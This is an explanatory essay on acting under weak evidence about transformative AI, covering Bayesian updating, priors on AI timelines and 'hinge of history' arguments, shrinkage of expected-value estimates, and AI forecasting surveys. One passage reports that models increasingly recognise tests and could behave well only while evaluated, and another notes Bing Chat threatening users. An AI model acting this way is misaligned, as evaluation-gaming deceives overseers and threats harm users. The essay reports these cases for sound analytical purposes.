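# Acting on weak evidence about the long-run course of transformative AI

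## What counts as weak evidence, and why decisions come before it is strong

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the course of history, and the people who have to prepare for that possibility cannot wait until they are sure. Governments write laws, companies release systems and foundations allocate money while researchers still disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, and with what effects. These decision-makers have to work out what to believe and what to do from early, ambiguous signs.

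A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not say which mistake is worse. Other writers make the asymmetry argument, which holds that waiting can do so much more harm than acting needlessly that even faint evidence is enough to act on.

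### Terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

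- It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that sped up one important science enormously and could do little else might be transformative without being AGI. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Karnofsky had in mind "fundamental, permanent changes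 in the nature of civilization", and thought that very few developments of any kind would qualify.

The definition also affects what can serve as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates a system's demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, because the three may come at different times. A high exam score is direct evidence about capability but only indirect evidence about social transformation.

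The long-run trajectory is the path civilisation follows over centuries or longer, including whether it survives. Someone can think transformative AI is likely and still doubt that anything people do today will affect that trajectory.

The remaining terms come from probability theory. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. A prior is the credence they have before they count a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a hypothesis:

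likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if it is false)

Weak evidence is an observation that is only somewhat more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a large AI developer doubles its spending on data centres. The probability of this might be 60 percent if transformative AI were five years away, and still 40 percent if it were not, because ordinary demand for AI products could justify the expense. The likelihood ratio is then 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. At a ratio of exactly 1, the observation would be no evidence at all. The doubling would be weak evidence about transformative AI even if public, audited accounts left no doubt that it had happened.

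Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 200 dollars, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus 20 dollars.

### Weak evidence, low probabilities and unreliable probabilities

Critics often call AI risk "speculative", which can mean three different things. The first is that the evidence is weak, as a single cough is weak evidence that a train passenger has flu. The second is that the probability is low, like the chance that a given ticket wins a fair lottery of ten million, though nobody doubts that figure. The third is that the probability is unreliable. For example, someone who knows nothing about two tennis players may give each a 50 percent chance of winning, then raise that to 90 percent for one of them after seeing their rankings.

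A probability can be tiny but completely dependable, like the lottery figure, or high but nearly worthless, like the tennis figure. Karnofsky kept size and reliability separate when he wrote in 2016 about the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He put it at 10 percent or more, and was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would support that estimate. He was highly confident that such an investigation would support an estimate of at least 1 percent. A plan that makes sense at 1 percent can therefore still make sense if the 10 percent estimate is much too high, unlike a plan that needs the full 10 percent.

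Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, use the word "uncertainty" only for cases where nobody can reliably estimate how likely or how severe a harm is. In their example, we may have strong evidence that advanced AI can help with certain hacking tasks and still be unable to reliably estimate how much more frequent or damaging cyberattacks will become across an economy.

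Some researchers and institutions decline to assign probabilities to AI outcomes. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), hold that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful because there are no past data against which to calibrate the estimate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also assigns no probabilities to its scenarios for AI up to 2030, which it treats as plausible futures, according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026).

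Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept part of the objection. They cannot estimate the risk from historical frequency, because no event has ever killed 5 billion people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They rely instead on near misses, statistical models and trends, and add that their estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. That seems right when every reasonable estimate supports the same decision about whether to act. When some reasonable estimates favor acting and others don't, Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint has real force, even though governments still have to decide.

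### Why strong evidence comes late

Decisions come before the evidence is strong partly because of the state of the science. Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence for some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but much thinner evidence for risks from future capabilities, where researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Tests do not fill the gap, because a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, which reduces the likelihood ratio of a good result. If a dangerous model can recognise a test and behave well during it, it will pass nearly as often as a safe one, so a pass is only weak evidence of safety.

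AI companies hold much of the better evidence. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal evaluations, and they leave much of this unpublished. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A regulator may therefore have much weaker evidence on a question than an engineer at one of these companies. Competition also discourages further testing, since a company that delays a release to do it risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

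The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Some rules, for instance, set a developer's duties by the amount of computing used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Even the scientists who summarise the evidence have trouble keeping up. Sarma and colleagues note that the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year.

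Casper and colleagues argue that evidence can also stay weak because policymakers demand too much proof before acting. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. A legal duty to disclose would have produced the kind of information that advocates of evidence-based policy ask for. If legislators require strong evidence of harm before they impose such a duty, they may never get that evidence.

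A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of destruction on every flight would still survive nine flights in a row about 39 percent of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). Nine successful flights are therefore weak evidence of safety, since they are only about 2.6 times more likely with a perfectly safe shuttle than with one that dangerous.

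Casper and colleagues also give historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and industries later used similar language to delay action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. These examples show that a demand for more evidence can serve people who profit from delay. They are less useful for judging how often early warnings deserve belief, because all of these warnings turned out to be true. A fair test would also include warnings that turned out to be false.

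The other side's position is also milder than the comparison with tobacco suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues quote, calls for a high standard of evidence where governments pursue "highly committal policy". Someone who accepts that standard can still support a light, reversible measure, such as a reporting duty, on much weaker evidence. The disagreement is over how much evidence a measure needs, given the burden it imposes.

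Sarma and colleagues doubt that the uncertainty will resolve before governments have to make consequential decisions about AGI. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Their model is defence planning, in which planners develop responses to a possible war over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its probability. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd warn that policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends could take. However, drafting a war plan takes very few resources compared with fighting a war, so the example of defence planning supports acting on weak evidence much better when the preparations are small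 than when they require large resources.

### Two versions of the asymmetry argument

A false alarm means acting on a sign of something that does not happen, and a missed warning means ignoring a sign of something that does. The asymmetry argument is that missed warnings about transformative AI do so much more harm than false alarms that weak evidence justifies action. People defend this argument in two ways, and a good objection to one may not work against the other.

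The first version rests on the enormous number of people who may live after us if humanity survives. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, threatens all of those people as well as everyone alive today. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present choices. On that view, even a very small reduction in existential risk can be worth more than almost anything else a government could buy. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument, combined with other plausible claims, implies that governments should impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. The argument also assumes that the absence of future generations would be an enormous moral loss, which many people deny.

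The second version compares the harm that a catastrophe would do to people now living with the cost of reducing the risk, as a government might do for a flood barrier. Shulman and Thornley defend this version, arguing that billions of people might die, so governments should do much more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all.

The second version requires less moral agreement but more facts. Its defenders must estimate how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how much of it a given measure would prevent, and the argument fails if the measure is too expensive or does too little. The first version is much harder to defeat on these grounds, because a large enough future can outweigh almost any expense. Its supporters see this as a reason to take the future seriously, while its critics see it as a sign that the reasoning has gone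 wrong.

### An agency with a billion dollars to spend

Suppose a government agency can spend 1 billion dollars now to prepare for transformative AI, for example on backup systems for essential services and staff trained to run them. If transformative AI arrives within five years, the country will lose 1 trillion dollars, and the preparation would cut that loss by 1 percent. If it arrives later or never, the money is wasted.

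The agency starts with a credence of 5 percent that transformative AI will arrive in time for the preparation to matter. Its analysts then notice three faint signs. A leading developer announces that AI systems are doing a growing share of its research. A panel of forecasters moves its expected date for transformative AI a few years earlier. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, begin to finish longer software projects than the past trend implied. Each sign is somewhat more likely if transformative AI is near, but each also has a more ordinary explanation. The developer may want to impress investors, the forecasters may be reacting to the developer's announcement, and AI may be better suited to software than to most other work.

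The agency's decision is easier than any real agency's would be, because it knows the size of the loss and exactly what its billion would achieve. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues complain that a bare forecast, such as a 20 percent chance of some event, is little help in judging whether a particular action would work. The agency also counts only dollars lost within five years, so the second version of the argument applies unless someone adds the far future to the calculation. But it lacks a dependable probability. It has to decide how far the three signs should move its 5 percent estimate, and whether the resulting credence is high enough to justify spending the money.

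## How much a weak sign should change a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the change that a piece of evidence should make to a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

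Suppose that each of the agency's three signs is twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive within five years as if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that the signs are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether transformative AI would arrive in that time, seeing one sign would not change the probability of the others. The agency starts at odds of 1 to 19 and doubles them three times, reaching 8 to 19. That is a probability of 8 in 27, or about 30 percent.

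Now suppose all three signs come from one source. The developer's announcement prompted the forecasters to revise their date, and the longer software projects are the results the developer announced. Given the announcement, the other two signs would appear whether or not transformative AI was near, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged. The agency should double its odds only once, to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 percent.

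This difference determines whether the agency should spend the money. Its preparations would cost 1 billion dollars and save 10 billion if transformative AI arrived in time, so they are worth making only if the agency's credence is above 10 percent. At 30 percent the expected saving is about 3 billion dollars, but at 9.5 percent it is about 950 million, slightly less than the cost.

Most real cases fall between these two. The forecasters may have reacted to the announcement but also known something of their own. Their revision might then have a ratio of 1.2 once the agency has counted the announcement. If the same is true of the software projects, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 2.9, which raises the agency's probability to about 13 percent.

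Signs about AI are often correlated because a few companies build the most capable systems and publish many of the test results, and the forecasters, journalists and officials who interpret those results read one another. Signs can also share a cause. When a company trains a model with far more computing power, its scores tend to rise on many tests, so ten higher scores may be evidence of little more than the added computing power. If test questions leak into the training data, several scores can rise together with no gain in ability.

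The agency also has to count the signs that did not appear. If a sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing when transformative AI is near and a 30 percent chance otherwise, the chance that it doesn't appear is 40 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.57. One missing sign of this kind would lower the agency's probability from 5 percent to 2.9 percent. Analysts who look through a hundred indicators and report the three most worrying therefore provide much weaker evidence than analysts who chose those three beforehand.

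### Where the prior comes from

The signs multiply the agency's starting odds, so an error in the prior carries through to the answer. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, built a prior for AGI from very little information. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, who has received one update a year on how much effort researchers have put in and whether they have succeeded. Davidson adds to the usual definition of AGI that the system must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

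Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, which gives a probability of success of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20 percent by the end of 2036.

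Davidson rejects this figure because of what the same rule implies about 1956. With no failures yet to count, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so fast. Davidson's remedy is to replace the initial 50 percent with a much lower "first-trial probability". If that probability is 1/N, then in the simplest version of the model:

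probability of success next year, after n years of failure = 1 ÷ (N + n)

To choose N, Davidson looked at how long comparable achievements took. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had pursued and reached took a median of 75 years. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that the annual probability of AGI should probably be below 1 in 130. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak, since AGI may not resemble any of the comparisons, and the list of goals leaves out fields that failed. Davidson uses them to arrive at a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300.

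With that central value, 64 years of failure lower the annual probability only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4 percent. So the failure to build AGI by 2020 was only weak evidence that it wouldn't be built soon afterwards. A much lower estimate requires believing that, even before the research began, AGI was likely to take many centuries.

The probability rises if the trials measure effort instead of time. Researchers and computing power have multiplied so quickly that the years up to 2036 contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI. Davidson's central estimate is 8 percent when the trials are researcher-years and 15 percent when they are increases in computing. Davidson then combined these versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got 8 percent by 2036. Plausible inputs give a range of 1 to 18 percent.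 For 2100 the estimate is 20 percent, with a range of 5 to 35.

The model deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, though Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. If we add the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the probability for any coming year falls slightly, even though AI improved enormously in that time. We have to account for that improvement separately, using likelihood ratios.

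We can also use the model to check the agency's 5 percent, if we take AGI as a proxy for transformative AI. With those six failures added, the simplest version gives about 1.3 percent for the next five years. Three independent signs, each with a ratio of 2, would raise that to 9.8 percent, just short of the 10 percent that the agency needs. An agency that starts at 5 percent must already have counted other evidence, such as recent progress in AI, and would be wrong to count that progress again when its analysts report it as a sign.

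### The prior for living at a decisive time

Some people think that what we do about transformative AI now will shape the whole long-run future, which is a much stronger claim than that transformative AI is near. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) considers the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a future containing an astronomical number of people. In MacAskill's sense, people are more influential the more expected good they can do by spending resources directly instead of investing them for later.

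MacAskill's prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. For example, if you know only that you live in Scotland, the probability that you are one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the probability that you are among the million most influential people ever is about 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, or 24 independent signs like the agency's. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide evidence millions of times stronger than a good trial does.

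MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the most important moment in history "fishy". If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, we conclude that nobody shuffled it, because that is much more likely than luck. Likewise, people whose reasoning leads them to this claim should suspect the reasoning. The statesman Li Si made a similar claim in ancient China when he told the king of Qin that the chance to conquer the rival states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

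Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, replied to an early version of the argument that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of prior. Ord argues that for an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, the prior should give more weight to early times, because if the event happens early it can't happen later. Applying Laplace's rule to the roughly 2,000 centuries that our species has survived gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 that such an event will happen this century. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which gives a probability of about 5 percent, and ordinary evidence could easily push that above 10 percent.

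MacAskill answered that this method gives wrong answers to similar questions. It would have required the first human to assign a 50 percent probability to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions more would follow. Ord would not apply it to strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's prior is tiny only because it assumes a vast future population, which nearly rules out extinction in the next century before anyone has looked at the dangers.

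The two priors partly concern different claims. Ord's is about whether a decisive event will happen this century, and MacAskill's is about whether people alive now are unusually able to affect the future. A decisive event could happen without anyone being able to do much about it. Still, Ord's objection seems right, and MacAskill accepted that earlier generations deserve more weight, though not as much as Ord gives them. *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* makes the related point that it is surprising to find ourselves so early in a long history, but quite reasonable to expect some early periods to be influential. In a published reply, *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2023) criticises MacAskill's arguments and finds the definition of influence ambiguous.

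A prior of 5 percent is 5 million times larger than a prior of 1 in 100 million, and no plausible run of news about AI could outweigh that difference. The agency does not have to choose between these priors, because its five-year losses could be just as large in a century of no special importance. The dispute matters mainly to people who defend the asymmetry argument by appealing to the far future.

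### Who has to prove what

Many people respond to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls this a reasonable first reaction and tries to turn it into a prior. For example, when a founder says that a startup will be the next Google, we think of the huge number of startups that weren't and ask what makes this one different. The burden of proof can then be expressed as the likelihood ratio that the evidence has to supply.

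Karnofsky put the probability that this is the most important century at 15 to 30 percent. Simply counting past and future centuries suggests a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, or far less if civilisation lasts for billions of years. But this century is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at its present rate for more than about 80 centuries. Karnofsky also thinks it reasonable to give a 10 percent chance that humanity will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, which averages about 1 in 1,000 per century. Raising that to 15 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 176, which would require at least eight independent signs with a ratio of 2 each. That ratio is large, but tens of thousands of times smaller than MacAskill's.

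Someone who claims only that transformative AI will arrive this century again needs much less evidence. Karnofsky gave that a probability of about two-thirds, compared with Davidson's prior of 20 percent for AGI. Moving from 20 percent to two-thirds means raising the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, a factor of 8. The agency's three signs together raise the odds by that much if they are independent.

Critics also argue for a low prior on the grounds that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might require it to grow many times faster. Karnofsky replies that growth accelerated over most of human history and could do so again, but he admits that the objection creates some doubt about very early dates. Another objection is that enthusiasts have always promised human-level AI soon. Karnofsky answers that the inflated forecasts came mostly between 1956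 and 1973, and that few experts after that expected human-level AI in the medium term. Most of the studies behind these replies, including Davidson's, came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead at the time, as he points out. The researchers were colleagues who reviewed each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate research groups would be.

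### Why large, rough estimates should shrink

So far the prior has been a probability that something will happen, but people also have priors about how much good an action will do. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied Bayes' rule to estimates of this good in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and treated the product as the value of a donation. Some of them argued that the stakes of human extinction are so high that charities working to prevent it must be the best if they have any imaginable chance of success.

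Karnofsky gives the example of two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate formalised this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score, then 3.66. That formula lowers the first restaurant's rating to about 3.97 stars, but the second's only to 4.70. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

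The calculation is simple if both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, a measure of its spread, and let the estimate be e, with an error whose standard deviation is t. Then:

adjusted estimate = (m × t² + e × s²) ÷ (s² + t²)

Suppose actions of some kind are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that one of them is worth 1,000 units, but the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1,000. The formula gives 1,001,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 1.001, so the estimate has made almost no difference. If the analyst could reduce the error's standard deviation to 10, the same estimate would give about 10.9.

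More extravagant claims should change our estimates even less if their errors grow with them. Karnofsky takes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of X whose error is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X rises above 1. He uses this to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. Someone who multiplies the stranger's number by a 0.01 percent chance that the threat is real will pay if the number is large enough. Under Karnofsky's formula, raising the number makes the threat count for less.

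That result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. In the example above, a true value of 1,000 would lie 999 standard deviations from the mean. Under a fat-tailed prior, extreme values are rare but possible. If we keep the old prior but set aside a 1-in-1,000 chance that the action is worth 1,000 units, the adjusted estimate is about 2.6. If the analyst instead claims a million units, and we had set aside a 1-in-a-million chance of that, the adjusted estimate is again about 2.6. Bigger claims no longer count for less, and they count for more if their prior probability falls more slowly than their size grows.

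Ord, in a comment on the article, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits cases like the mugging. Karnofsky later ran into the same difficulty. The worked example in his *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses fat-tailed distributions and reports medians because the means came out unrealistically high. He maintains that the same general points hold for means, but a defender of the asymmetry argument would challenge him on this, because an expected value is a mean.

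The effects of new technologies probably do have fat tails, since a few inventions, such as the steam engine, mattered vastly more than the typical one. A normal prior is therefore too dismissive of large claims about AI. But even the fat-tailed prior turned an estimate of 1,000 into 2.6, so it gives no support to people who take such estimates at face value. Karnofsky also objects to a common shortcut, in which someone feels too unsure to assign a probability below one in a million, multiplies one in a million by 10^50 future lives, and concludes that a donation saves 10^44 lives in expectation. That person has gone from confusion to near-certainty that the donation is enormously valuable. (Whether to ignore such small probabilities altogether is a separate question.)

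Averaging more estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. The average of three independent estimates, each with an error of 1,000, has an error of about 577. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because all three analysts used the same growth model, the average still has an error of about 931.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that are right on average can still mislead someone who compares many of them and picks the highest. The highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards, so the chosen option will usually be worth less than estimated. This is called the optimizer's curse, a term from a 2006 paper by two researchers at Duke University. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the average is about 2, according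 to Muehlhauser in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimizer's curse weakens when one option really is better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an error in the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73 percent of the time, so an option can be the right choice and still be worth much less than its estimate.

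Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate towards a prior before comparing them, which removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, raises the problem of where the probability distributions would come from. A company that has run thousands of experiments on its website can work out a prior from the results, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to prepare for transformative AI. Avoiding formal calculation does not avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that donors who compare options informally are also choosing among uncertain and possibly biased judgements.

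The agency in the example avoids the curse only because it has a single proposal and knows exactly what it would achieve. A real agency might compare 30 proposals, each with an estimated net benefit that could easily be wrong by 3 billion dollars. Even if all 30 were worth nothing, the one with the highest estimate would probably appear to be worth about 6 billion. The same thing can happen to a philanthropist who compares every possible catastrophe and funds work on the one with the highest estimated stakes. AI may still be the right choice, but the estimate of its stakes needs to come down before anyone uses it to decide how much to spend.

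## Forecasts from surveys, tournaments and expert panels

One of the agency's three signs was that a panel of forecasters now expected transformative AI a few years sooner than it had before. Relying on forecasters is easier for an agency than applying Bayes' rule to every piece of news. Forecasters already follow test results, company announcements and spending, and they use their judgement to combine this evidence into a single probability or date. Researchers collect these judgements in surveys, which take each specialist a few minutes; in tournaments, where participants work on their forecasts for months and compete for prizes; and from panels, whose members answer repeated rounds of questions.

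### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the previous survey, in summer 2022, the 50 percent date was 2060.

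Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 95, 30 and 25 percent, the average is 50 percent, though two of the three think it unlikely.

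The form of the question strongly affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the researchers to name the years matching a set of probabilities, and this group put the 50 percent point at about 2040, 17 years ahead. The other half gave probabilities for a set of years, and their answers put it at about 2057, 34 years ahead.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Another group of respondents estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their 50 percent date was 2116. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks, although the two should be close because machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. They note that the people asked about occupations first had to give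 dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. The 2116 date also depends more on the shape of the fitted curves, because the questions with fixed years usually stopped at 50 years ahead.

Either development would easily count as transformative AI, so an official who wants to know when AI researchers expect it could quote 2047 or 2116 from the same survey.

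The surveys are more useful for tracking change, because the wording has stayed almost the same. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved by 13 years, to 2047, in little more than a year. Even researchers who were asked the more cautious form of the question forecast a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022, so opinion did shift. But the researchers had all just seen the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. If most of them were reacting to the same events, their 2,778 answers should count as far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

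Researchers' forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined 50 percent date moved from 2062 to 2076. An agency that reacted to every revision would have become less concerned in 2019 and much more concerned in 2023.

The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, responds in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation did not mention risk. Also, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent when asked about extinction or a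 similarly permanent loss of human power. That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but people who have hardly thought about a subject are a poor source of probabilities. AI Impacts itself treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, demanded much more of its participants than a survey, which takes about fifteen minutes to complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results. The 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers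 are probably swapped, because the same write-up lists answers from 88 superforecasters.

Participants went through four stages, in which they discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates. The institute offered money for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. They differed most over AI:

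| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so for questions about dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. Those with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among all AI experts and 0.24 percent among the top-scoring fifth, a group of only five people. Superforecasters' better scores came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who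 form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. High scores may therefore reflect familiarity with that community as much as knowledge of the world.

The institute wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Few changed their minds, even among the most active participants, partly for practical reasons. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

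But the forecasts suggest that the disagreement had a more basic cause than the format. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Their views on AI seem to have come partly from a general sense of how fragile civilisation is, which months of discussion about AI would do little to change. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

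Estimates of very unlikely events can depend on whether people give them as odds or percentages. The institute also surveyed members of the public, and those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect would matter for an estimate like 0.38 percent.

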